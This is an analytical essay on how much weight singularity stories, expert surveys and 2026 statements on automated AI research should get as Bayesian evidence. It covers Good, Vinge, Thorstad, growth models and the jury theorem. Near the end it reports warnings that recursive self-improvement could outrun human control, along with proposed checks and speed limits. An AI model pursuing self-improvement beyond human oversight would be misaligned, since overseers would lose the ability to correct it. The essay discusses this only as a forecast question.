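# How Much Repeated Speculative Narratives About AI Should Count as Evidence for a Technological Singularity

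## What a singularity forecast claims, and when a story is evidence for it

The technological singularity is a hypothesised period in which progress driven by artificial intelligence becomes too fast for ordinary forecasting to work. The usual proposed mechanism is an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and each round of improvement makes the next one faster or larger. Mathematicians published the idea in the 1950s and 1960s, and novelists, engineers, company founders and journalists have retold it since. Some people take the story's persistence as a reason to believe it, while others take it as a sign that the story is a myth. Settling this disagreement requires establishing what the forecast claims and how a story could be evidence for it.

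### The first tellers

The term "singularity" comes from an obituary, *John von Neumann*, in which Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with his friend and fellow mathematician about the accelerating progress of technology. This acceleration seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not continue in its familiar form. Ulam's account is a single second-hand sentence that doesn't mention thinking machines.

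The mechanism came from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In 1959 he imagined building a machine with the mind of a very clever human, teaching it how it was built and asking it to design a better one, after which there would be an "explosive development in science". Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making organisation, quotes his guesses at the date, 1978, and the cost, which works out at about half a billion dollars, give or take a factor of ten. His better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which most writers date to 1965, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good reasoned that the machine could design better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far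 behind. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician who also wrote science fiction, applied Ulam's word to Good's mechanism. In a 1983 magazine column, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he compared the coming change to the space-time at the centre of a black hole. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA-sponsored symposium that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge (2010) kept the same dates in *The Technological Singularity*, and 2030 is still about four years away. In 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a mass readership with *The Singularity Is Near*, which defined the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid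 and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He expected it around 2045.

### Three claims under one name

These four were not forecasting quite the same thing. Vinge thought von Neumann still had normal progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intellect the essence of a singularity. Kurzweil defines it by the pace of change. The label covers at least three claims: that AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, will arrive; that AI will then speed up its own development; and that this acceleration will end in a singularity.

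Writers often combine the claim that human-level AI is coming with the claim that a singularity will follow. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, began with human-level AI and went on to what might come shortly afterwards, an "intelligence explosion" or "technological singularity", as if these were two names for one event. But a person can expect human-level AI without expecting a singularity. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, expected superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years but no runaway improvement after them, mainly because skill at a task differs from skill at getting better at it. He pointed out that deep learning had transformed speech recognition, but people had made every improvement to deep learning itself.

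The third claim also doesn't follow from the second, as simple arithmetic shows. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, repeats a calculation by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years of research, and AIs running on those computers take over the research. After the first doubling the researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three. The intervals 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to four years, so infinitely many doublings would happen within four years. Hutter thought the laws of physics would likely rule out a literal infinity, though something short of it could still be vast. In Walsh's series, each generation of AI improves on the last by only half as much as the previous improvement, so a machine that starts at 1 and gains ½, then ¼, then ⅛, never gets past 2.

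In both cases AI keeps improving AI forever, but one leads to a singularity and the other never produces a machine even twice as good as the one that started the process. The outcome depends on whether the gains shrink from one round to the next, and neither the arrival of AGI nor the existence of a feedback loop determines that.

The probability of a singularity by this route is the chance of AGI, times the chance of self-acceleration given AGI, times the chance of a singularity given both. With invented figures of 80%, 50% and 30%, that comes to 12%. Someone who then becomes certain of AGI, and changes nothing else, should raise their estimate only to 15%. Much of what people cite as evidence for a singularity is really about the chance of AGI.

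### A wording that could turn out false

"Irreversibly transformed" is hard to test, since it could arguably describe what railways did to society. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey in which the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers about a more specific claim. Some people argue that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and that this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. The median respondent in 2023 gave about an even chance that this argument was "broadly correct".

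Turning that argument into a forecast requires two changes. First, "could" becomes "does", because a claim that something could happen can be true even if it never happens. Second, the forecast must be about an event. The respondents were rating an argument, and a person might call an argument broadly correct while doubting that the event will ever happen. The resulting forecast is that within less than five years, a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and development makes technological progress more than ten times faster. The rest of this report considers the probability of that claim.

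The wording is still imperfect. Ten times faster means roughly a decade's progress in a year, but technological progress has no agreed unit. Walsh raised a related worry about intelligence, where exponential growth becomes a straight line when measured on a logarithmic scale. The wording also leaves out Vinge's superhuman minds and his opaque future. Grace and colleagues asked separately about AI vastly better than humans, which seems right, because a forecast could be correct about a tenfold speed-up and wrong about a superhuman mind, or the reverse. But the wording does include a number and a time limit, so a sceptic and a believer could look at the same decade and agree on whether the forecast had come true.

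### Four kinds of story

Here, a narrative is any account of how the future of AI will go. Narratives come in four kinds, with very different commitments.

Fiction does not claim to be true. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) calls HAL 9000, the malign spaceship computer of *2001*, science fiction's most famous superintelligence. In expert speculation, a knowledgeable person says in their own name what they think will happen, as Good did. A written scenario, such as *AI 2027* (2025), is a detailed, dated story of one possible future, offered for others to examine or test. A press retelling passes on one of the other three. In October 2005, The Christian Science Monitor's *Progress at light speed* presented Kurzweil's thesis and his date of 2045, which brought the idea to more readers but did not add a second forecaster.

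The kinds of story overlap. Good remarked that people seldom made his point outside science fiction, and added that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously. Vinge wrote both science fiction and serious argument. Hutter traced the idea from science fiction to popular science magazines and, only decades later, to serious philosophers. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, complained that fiction had also distorted the serious debate. The word had become so closely tied to films such as *Terminator* that critics attacked film plots and believed they had refuted the hypothesis, though nearly all the careful writers on the subject had rejected the robot uprising. The kind of story suggests where to look for its evidential weight, if any, but doesn't determine how much it has.

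### Bayes' rule, and the number that matters

The standard account of how evidence should change a belief is Bayes' rule, and its most convenient form uses odds. Write H for the claim and E for a piece of evidence, here the fact that someone has told a certain story. The probability of H after learning E is P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E), where P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true. The probability that H is false, after learning E, has the same form with "not H" in place of H. Divide the first by the second and P(E) cancels:

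P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

Posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The prior is the credence before the evidence, and the posterior is the credence after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

A reader who gives the singularity claim a probability of 10% has odds of 1 to 9. She reads a story and judges that people would be twice as likely to tell it if a singularity were coming as if it were not. This likelihood ratio of 2 raises her odds to 2 to 9, a probability of 2/11, or about 18%. If she judges that people would be equally likely to tell the story either way, the ratio is 1 and she should stay at 10%, however gripping the story is. A ratio of one half would lower her probability to about 5%. Raising it to 50% would require a ratio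 of 9, which is high for a story.

The formula does not include how vivid a story is or how often people repeat it. Suppose there are 1,000 possible worlds, of which 100 are heading for a singularity and 900 are not. If people tell the story in 80% of the first group and 40% of the second, it appears in 80 singularity worlds and 360 others, so the probability of a singularity given the story is 80 out of 440, or 18%. If the story is rarer, and people tell it in 8% of the first group and 4% of the second, it appears in 8 singularity worlds and 36 others, and the probability is still 18%. If people tell it in 99% of both groups, the probability is 99 out of 990, or 10%, the same as before the reader heard the story. A story that people would tell whether or not a singularity was coming is therefore not evidence for one, even if the reader hears it every day.

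The volume of stories can still matter, but only if that volume is more likely when the claim is true. Vinge suggested that it would be. He wrote that the notion of a singularity would become commonplace as the event drew nearer, and he listed the ever faster spread of radical ideas among the symptoms of its approach. By his reckoning, the delay before an idea caught on had shrunk from decades to about eighteen months, though he allowed that his own imagination might be fading with age. This estimates the top half of the ratio, which is how likely the spread would be if a singularity were coming. He also tried to imagine the symptoms of a world in which no singularity would develop, which is the bottom half, but his answer concerned hardware, whose performance curves would level off in the early 2000s. He did not estimate how commonplace the idea would have become in such a world, and without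 that estimate its spread is very weak evidence.

The ratio's denominator is harder to estimate than it looks, because "no singularity" covers many different futures. In Walsh's, for example, machines become superhuman without an intelligence explosion. People there would presumably talk about a singularity often, perhaps as much as they would if one were coming. The more probable that kind of future is, the closer the ratio is to 1.

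The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Walsh quotes, argued in 2008 that being able to visualise a future "is not evidence that it is likely or even possible". He listed domed cities, jet-pack commuting and nuclear-powered cars, all familiar ideas in his childhood that never arrived. In Bayesian terms, he was proposing a likelihood ratio of 1. His list gives some support to that, but it includes only failures, and estimating the ratio would also require knowing how many imagined futures did arrive.

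The same calculation applies to sceptical stories. A column claiming that AI is all hype and that another "AI winter" (a collapse of funding and interest) is due should lower credence in the singularity only if such columns are more likely when no singularity is coming than when one is. Vinge expected them in either case, writing in 1993 that the critics of machine intelligence would "have good press" for a while yet.

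If the prior is exactly zero, no likelihood ratio can change it. Good, himself a Bayesian, gave the existence of God a small positive probability so that he could still learn from new data, according to Gizmodo. The prior may also already reflect the stories, because hardly anyone now forms a first opinion about AI without having encountered HAL or a later character like him. A reader whose 10% already includes the stories' influence counts them twice if she then updates on them.

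### Three ways a story can bear on a forecast

A story can work as testimony, which is evidence that a particular person believes a claim. Its weight depends on whether that person would be less likely to believe the claim if it were false. It also depends on the person's track record and on how many people passed the claim along. We know of von Neumann's singularity through the memory of his friend Ulam. Ulam judged most of von Neumann's guesses about events before and during the Second World War amazingly correct, but the calamity that von Neumann thought extremely likely soon after the war never came.

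A story can also work as an argument. Good's paragraph would be just as strong if it were anonymous, because a reader can check its steps. She might accept that designing machines is an intellectual activity but still doubt, as Walsh does, that each machine could keep improving on the last by enough to matter. An argument can change her credence when she first encounters it, because she may not have thought of it herself. Encountering it for the hundredth time gives her no further reason to update unless she had misunderstood it before, because the steps are the same.

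Finally, a story can help cause what it describes. Hutter saw enthusiasm for the singularity growing together with the belief that human-level machines were within reach, alongside a new conference series on AGI and projects to emulate whole brains, and found it "hard to tell what is cause and effect". A story makes the outcome more likely if it draws talent and money into building such systems, and less likely if it frightens governments into slowing the work. These effects don't depend on whether the author was well informed or reasoned soundly, so a reader who uses a story in this way needs to find out who acted on it and what they did.

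## The view that repeated stories count for almost nothing

People have reasons to tell singularity stories that have nothing to do with whether a singularity is coming. The stories sell books and cinema tickets, entertain people who enjoy being frightened, and inspire engineers and investors who want to work on something momentous. The historian Henry Adams told a version before anyone had built an electronic computer. Fisher and Severini recount in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that he started from the doubling rate of coal extraction, derived a "Law of Acceleration", extended it to human thought, and in 1909 expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Adams had no evidence about AI. A sceptic can argue that if people tell the story with or without such evidence, hearing it should barely change anyone's credence.

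### A ceiling on the likelihood ratio

This argument puts the likelihood ratio near 1, and it also sets a limit that no amount of repetition can exceed. Let E be the whole body of retellings, taken together as one piece of evidence, and let H be the claim that a singularity is coming. No probability is greater than 1, so the top of the ratio, P(E | H), is at most 1. Therefore:

P(E | H) / P(E | not H) ≤ 1 / P(E | not H)

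The denominator of the ratio is the probability that people would have told all these stories even if no singularity was coming. If that probability is 0.8, the ratio is at most 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. A reader who starts with a 10% estimate of a singularity (odds of 1 to 9) would then end at 12.2% at most (odds of 1.25 to 9). The ratio reaches 1.25 only if the stories were certain to appear if a singularity was coming. If they were only 90% likely to appear, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125 and the reader ends at 11.1%.

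If the same reader treated ten retellings as ten separate pieces of evidence, each with a ratio of 1.25, the combined ratio would be about 9.3 and their estimate would rise from 10% to 51%. But this calculation assumes that in a world without a singularity each story independently has an 80% chance of appearing, so all ten appear together only about 11% of the time. That contradicts the reader's belief that the whole set had an 80% chance of appearing anyway.

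The figure of 0.8 is invented, and the conclusion depends heavily on it:

| Probability that people would tell the stories anyway | Highest possible ratio | Highest credence for a reader who starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.05 | 10.5% |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 12.2% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 18.2% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 35.7% |

The ceiling also depends on how finely a reader describes the evidence. Whether or not a singularity is coming, people would very likely keep telling stories about runaway AI in some form, but they would be extremely unlikely to write exactly the novels, papers and columns that exist. For evidence described that finely, the ceiling is too high to be useful. The sceptic can answer that most of the extra detail cancels out, because the name of a film's computer is equally probable with or without a coming singularity. That seems right for film computers, but less obviously right for details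 such as who is telling the story and what they have seen in their own laboratory. A reader has to estimate the ratio for those details directly.

The same limit applies to sceptical stories as evidence against a singularity. If there is an 80% chance that people would write columns about AI hype even with a singularity on its way, those columns can lower the odds of a singularity by at most a fifth. A 10% credence then falls no lower than 8.2%, however many columns appear.

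If the ratio is near 1, the stories aren't evidence against the singularity either. Someone who raised their estimate from 10% to 30% because of the stories, and then learned that people would have told them whether or not a singularity was coming, should go back to 10%. Going lower would take another reason, because a story's popularity doesn't make the event it describes less likely.

### Why detailed stories persuade

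If stories are such weak evidence, part of the reason they still convince people is that detail makes a forecast more believable when it should make it less so. Adding a detail can never make a forecast more probable, because every future in which A and B both happen is also a future in which A happens. A scenario with ten steps, each 90% likely given the ones before, has only about a 35% chance of coming true in full, even though each step can make the next one easier to believe.

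In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional forecasters or planners. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations sometime in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, so the less probable event got an estimate more than three times as high. Estimates were also higher for a 30% fall in American oil consumption combined with a dramatic rise in oil prices (0.36%) than for the fall alone (0.22%).

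No forecaster saw both versions, so none contradicted themselves, and all the estimates were below 1%. The experiment shows that supplying a cause made an outcome seem more likely to professional forecasters, but not that vivid scenarios would push someone from 10% to 90%.

John Carroll's *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978) went further by giving its subjects no new facts or causes. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory then rated it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory. A second experiment, on a college football team's prospects, had a similar result. Carroll decided who imagined what, so the exercise contained no information about the election and had a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, yet it changed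 people's expectations. His subjects did this once, shortly before giving their answers, so the study doesn't show how much a lifetime of films about AI changes expectations.

Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that an intelligence explosion is likely, but he was an early critic of using fiction to support it. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he complained that when he raised the subject of advanced AI, people answered with *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. They knew the films were fiction but reasoned from them as though they were past cases. Yudkowsky objected that novelists have to pick one outcome and can't spread probability over many, as forecasters do. He illustrated this with a parody in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability and an iron crowbar with 20%. Novelists also pick for drama, which rules out many plausible futures.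 A viewer who rejects a film's ending may still start thinking about AI from the place the screenwriter chose, and so may a viewer who dismisses the singularity because it sounds like a film.

*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a January 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum (a site for people who try to use evidence to decide how to do the most good), extended the complaint from fiction to forecasts that AGI will arrive soon. The post argued that a narrative can feel probable because each event follows naturally from the last, even if nothing in the real world works that way, and that someone can always write one with a different ending. One of its examples was a parable from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In the parable, a king threatens to kill alchemists who fail to make gold, and they keep trying. The post took the gold to stand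 for godlike AI, which nobody can make, but Yudkowsky and Soares meant it to stand for controlling such an AI.

The post also criticised the forecasting models behind *AI 2027* as full of hidden assumptions. A commenter pointed out that this part of the post cited only two blog posts. Another objected that benchmarks and measured trends are evidence, even if they are weak, and that carrying on as before is also a decision made under uncertainty. The author replied that "evidence" was used in the policy-making sense, meaning rigorous studies that other studies corroborate. Stories can't be evidence in that sense, but they can be in the Bayesian sense, where the sceptic argues that they barely count.

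The low probability of each story also doesn't imply that a singularity is improbable. *AI 2027* describes one detailed path, but the chance of a singularity is the sum over every path that leads to one. Likewise, a detailed story in which investors lose patience, a large laboratory fails and research stalls for a decade is improbable, but progress could stall in many other ways. To argue that a singularity is improbable, a sceptic needs reasons that apply to all the paths.

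### Thorstad's case against the growth

The philosopher Thorstad (2024) offers reasons of that kind in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that self-improving machines would then gain intelligence at an accelerating rate for long enough to become orders of magnitude more intelligent than us. Even very fast growth falls short of what some writers have described. If intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) popularized the subject, it takes less than eighteen months, and intelligence approaches infinity at month eighteen.

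Thorstad begins by saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He defines an extraordinary claim as one with a low prior probability, so the principle follows from Bayes' rule. He doesn't give a number, but suppose the prior is 1%. Raising it to 50% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99. Stories with a combined likelihood ratio of at most 1.25 could raise it only to about 1.25%.

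The argument's weak point is its basis for the low prior. Thorstad says sustained growth of this kind would be unusual, and one reason it is unusual is that growth tends to run into the obstacles he later describes. A reader who starts at 1% because growth usually slows, then lowers that figure because of those same obstacles, counts the same consideration twice. The case for a low probability therefore has to rest mostly on the obstacles.

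One obstacle is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, so the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs approved by the American regulator, but by the 2000s it produced fewer than one. Research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold from 1971 to 2014, and companies kept chips improving at the same pace only by using far more money and labour. Thorstad thinks AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem and not from who is working on it.

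Bottlenecks are another obstacle. In Thorstad's example, an AI can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the last tenth, so the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. The claim considered here is that technological progress becomes more than ten times faster. If research works like the process in the example, this claim is false whenever a tenth of the work stays at its old speed. If only a twentieth does, AI would have to do everything else more than nineteen times faster for the claim to be true. The work that stays at its old speed could include factories, power stations and experiments that take a fixed time.

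Thorstad also points to physical limits. The best transistors are only about ten times the diameter of an atom, chips overheat if too much energy passes through them, and a new semiconductor plant costs billions of dollars. He also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew by a factor of 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. The strength of this argument depends on how performance is measured, since a steady rise in chess rating could represent a small or a large increase in what a machine can do.

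Thorstad then argues that two well-known defences of the singularity do not overcome these doubts. David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, proposed that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He supported this by comparing Alan Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who did not. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the start of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. Bostrom's argument assumed that computers had been doubling in capacity under roughly constant research effort, which would mean improvement was getting easier. But the eighteen-fold fall in productivity means effort had risen enormously, so improvement was getting harder.

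*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) makes the simpler sceptical argument that no system has shown sustained, open-ended self-improvement without people in the sixty years since Good described an intelligence explosion. The singularity claim is about what happens once AI does nearly all research and development. Until then, no explosion is expected whether the claim is true or false, so under the same test as the stories, its absence has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

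### Diminishing returns and the published replies

Economists' growth models show that ideas can get steadily harder to find while progress still accelerates. In the version that *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses, the outcome depends on two quantities. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and I the amount of research going into it. Then:

growth rate of A = c × I^λ / A^β

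Here c is a constant, λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra research, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose AI does the research on a fixed stock of computers. Doubling the software's efficiency doubles the research they can do, so I rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ − β). Progress therefore speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows if λ is smaller.

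As an invented example, let λ be 0.8 and β be 0.5. When the software doubles in efficiency, research is worth 1.74 times as much and further progress is 1.41 times as hard, so the growth rate rises by 23%. If β is 1 instead, further progress is twice as hard and the growth rate falls by 13%. Ideas get harder to find in both cases. Thorstad knows that such models exist, and says that many arguments for the singularity build in falling research productivity. His pond example shows that β is greater than zero, but the dispute is over whether β is greater than λ, and falling productivity in drugs or farming can't settle that for AI software. The best evidence so far comes from software research, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes it as inconclusive evidence that explosive growth may be possible.

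The replies help less with bottlenecks. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) asks whether AI researchers could make up for a shortage of computing power for experiments by thinking harder. If thought and computing power are only useful together, they can't, and self-improvement stalls however many AI researchers there are. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models both problems at once, with research capacity growing only as fast as the slower of two processes, the growth of effective computing power and the shrinking of the share of tasks that only humans can do. An explosion happens only if the slower process outpaces the rising difficulty of ideas. This model answers Thorstad's point about ideas but also makes his point about bottlenecks precise.

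*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, gives the sceptic further support on the most extreme version of the hypothesis, in which growth approaches infinity in a finite time. It shows that this requires the time for one round of self-improvement to fall rapidly towards zero. Otherwise, even astronomically large gains per round won't produce it. That makes such growth harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. But Ord also describes a class of growth that is faster than exponential and never reaches infinity in a finite time. A tenfold speed-up within five years doesn't require infinite growth, so someone could accept Ord's result and still think the speed-up likely.

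Other replies defend a more modest claim than the one Thorstad attacks. *rebooting the singularity* announces a paper, written with Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, that answers recent sceptics. The paper defines the hypothesis as a period of rapid technological progress after AI systems become able to contribute to AI research, which doesn't require machines a thousand times more intelligent than people. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* accepts that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but considers it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI's capabilities in ways that matter for safety. The claim considered here falls between these claims and Thorstad's target. His low prior therefore doesn't apply to it unchanged, but his bottleneck argument does.

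### Inevitability and invented probabilities

Some people who retell the story say that a singularity, or at least a transformation of society by AI, is inevitable. Fisher and Severini argue that technical knowledge alone can't justify such confidence, which also requires answers to three questions: whether non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology, and whether technological progress will keep accelerating, hold steady or stagnate. Calling the outcome inevitable requires certainty about all three. Someone who is 80% confident in each answer, and treats the three as independent, can be only about 51% confident in all of them together.

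Fisher and Severini also think that old assumptions can shape newer, more respectable evidence. Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and relied on surveys of experts instead. But about 68% of the respondents came from conferences run by the survey's creators, and people who answer a survey about AGI probably take the idea seriously already. Fisher and Severini suspect that singularity thinking had influenced the answers, so the survey's figures partly reflected the story itself.

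The sceptics also make assumptions. Theodore Modis, a long-standing critic of Kurzweil, holds that growth under competition follows an S-curve, rising quickly and then levelling off. In 2005 he fitted one to internet use and expected it to settle at around 72%. Internet use in the United States is now about 92%. Modis offered his figure as a rough illustration, but the error shows that the claim that growth always levels off is not much help without knowing when.

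The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, reject probability estimates for human extinction by AI, and much of their argument also applies to a singularity. A forecaster can justify a probability from past cases, as a car insurer does, or from a theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroid strikes. Narayanan and Kapoor find no similar past cases and no reliable theory for extinction by AI, which leaves forecasters with personal judgement. In a tournament where forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

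They argue that a good record on other questions doesn't make these guesses reliable. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives an estimate below 1%. Telling the two apart with 95% confidence would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule. They also expect the guesses to be too high, because people who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and because a high estimate can signal commitment within the AI safety community.

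The scoring argument applies only to very rare events, and people disagree about whether a singularity is one. The point about the lack of past cases applies better to a singularity. The growth models provide a theory of sorts, but nobody has measured λ and β well enough to get a reliable probability from it. That uncertainty counts against confident low numbers as much as confident high ones, including the sceptic's 0.8 for the chance that people would have told the stories anyway. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, agrees that estimates of AI catastrophe have little empirical evidence behind them and that experts often rely on their best guesses, but he allows that those guesses may be the best evidence available.

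## The view that agreement among experts carries real weight

Most people can't work out for themselves whether AI research will outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, but they still need some view of how likely it is. The usual advice is to shift that view towards the opinion of people who can judge. A patient asks a doctor about a drug instead of weighing the trials herself, and trusts the answer more if several doctors agree.

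Bayes' rule supports a layperson who gives weight to expert agreement. She would probably find a well-written case for an intelligence explosion convincing whether or not it was sound, so her being convinced has a likelihood ratio near 1 and is little evidence that the case is sound. A specialist is more likely to accept the case if it is sound than if it is flawed, so the specialist's acceptance is stronger evidence than her own.

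Lewis (2017) takes this much further in *In defence of epistemic modesty*. He argues that in virtually all cases a person's credence "should be dominated by the balance of credence" among those at least as well placed to judge, and that the view the person finds most persuasive should count for almost nothing. On this view, a reader who finds Thorstad's objections compelling should mostly ignore that and ask what an idealised consensus of experts would say.

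Lewis also distinguishes two kinds of credence that people tend to confuse. Someone's credence "by my lights" is what they would believe from the evidence and arguments alone, say 80%. Their credence "all things considered" also takes into account what others think, and might be 60%. He recommends acting on the second but usually reporting the first, because anyone who averages opinions that have already moved towards each other counts some of them twice.

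A commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty* illustrated the danger with a crowd guessing a cow's weight one at a time, where each guess mixes the person's own observation with the average guess so far. The more people defer to that average, the more slowly the crowd approaches the true weight. If everyone after the first person bases 90% of their guess on the average and 10% on their own observation, the first person's observation still makes up about 66% of the average after a hundred guesses, compared with 1% if no one deferred.

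Another objection, from a commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty distillation*, is that experts on knowledge might themselves reject strong modesty, in which case a modest person should reject it too. According to Daoust's *Should Agents Be Immodest?*, many philosophers have indeed argued that rational people must regard their own standards as among the best available. Daoust defends modesty only in some social settings, such as juries, where people with limited abilities cooperate. The objection is a reason against letting experts' views dominate one's own in virtually every case, but a layperson can still move some way towards them.

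She also has to decide who the experts are. A singularity forecast depends on machine learning, the economics of research and how fast factories and laboratories can change, and few people know all three well.

### The jury theorem

The claim that many agreeing experts are better than one has a precise version, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose 101 judges answer a yes-or-no question, each with a 60% chance of being right. The probability that a majority is right is the sum, for k from 51 to 101, of

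C(101, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(101 − k)

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose which k judges are right. The sum comes to about 98%. On average 60.6 judges are right, with a standard deviation of about 4.9, so a wrong majority requires a result roughly two standard deviations below the average. Three such judges give a correct majority 65% of the time, and eleven give one 75% of the time.

Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that the question has two possible answers, that each judge is more likely to be right than wrong, that the judges vote for what they believe, and that their errors are independent given the correct answer. Small changes in the judges' skill can greatly change the result. If each of 101 judges is right 51% of the time, the majority is right only 58% of the time. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time, and adding judges lowers that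 figure further. Nobody has a record of forecasting singularities, so nobody knows whether AI experts are more likely to be right than wrong about them.

The 98% is also an average over all the votes that might occur, so a reader who has seen the actual vote should use its margin instead. If judges are right 60% of the time whichever answer is true, each "yes" multiplies the odds by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 and each "no" divides them by 1.5. A vote of 51 to 50 is therefore only as much evidence as one judge's opinion. A vote of 61 to 40 has a likelihood ratio of 1.5^21, or about 5,000, which would raise a reader's probability from 10% to 99.8%. That increase is far too large when the judges are researchers who read the same papers and talk to each other, because the calculation assumes their judgments are independent.

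### What the 2026 statements claim

Using the theorem or Lewis's rule requires knowing what the experts believe about the claim in question. Most of the prominent 2026 statements that look like evidence of those beliefs make a different claim.

The most detailed of these is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The research organisation GovAI dates it to 28 September in its summary, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reported that the company researchers signed in a personal capacity.

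They expect AI systems to automate most, and possibly all, AI research within a few years. They consider an intelligence explosion possible but give no probability for one, and they write that the productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold for triggering it. They think several frictions could prevent one, mostly the diminishing returns and bottlenecks that Thorstad stressed, but also a possible shortage of training data and the length of a single training run, which can take three months or more.

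Chan and colleagues use a quantity r to account for diminishing returns. It equals λ / β in the growth model described earlier, so progress accelerates when r is above 1. Their central estimates, from work by Ho and Whitfill, run from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI. If r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. The claim considered here is similar but concerns technological progress in general. Chan and colleagues allow that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up that broader progress much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

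Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, goes further in one respect, by reporting that AI has begun to speed up its own development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it is increasingly able to build its successors. He calls this recursive self-improvement and thinks it is "starting to happen" across the industry. He warns that the process could outrun human control if "left unchecked", but he doesn't forecast that it will, and he proposes checks: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and then coordination between governments. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. If he expects the limits to work, he could consistently think a singularity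 unlikely.

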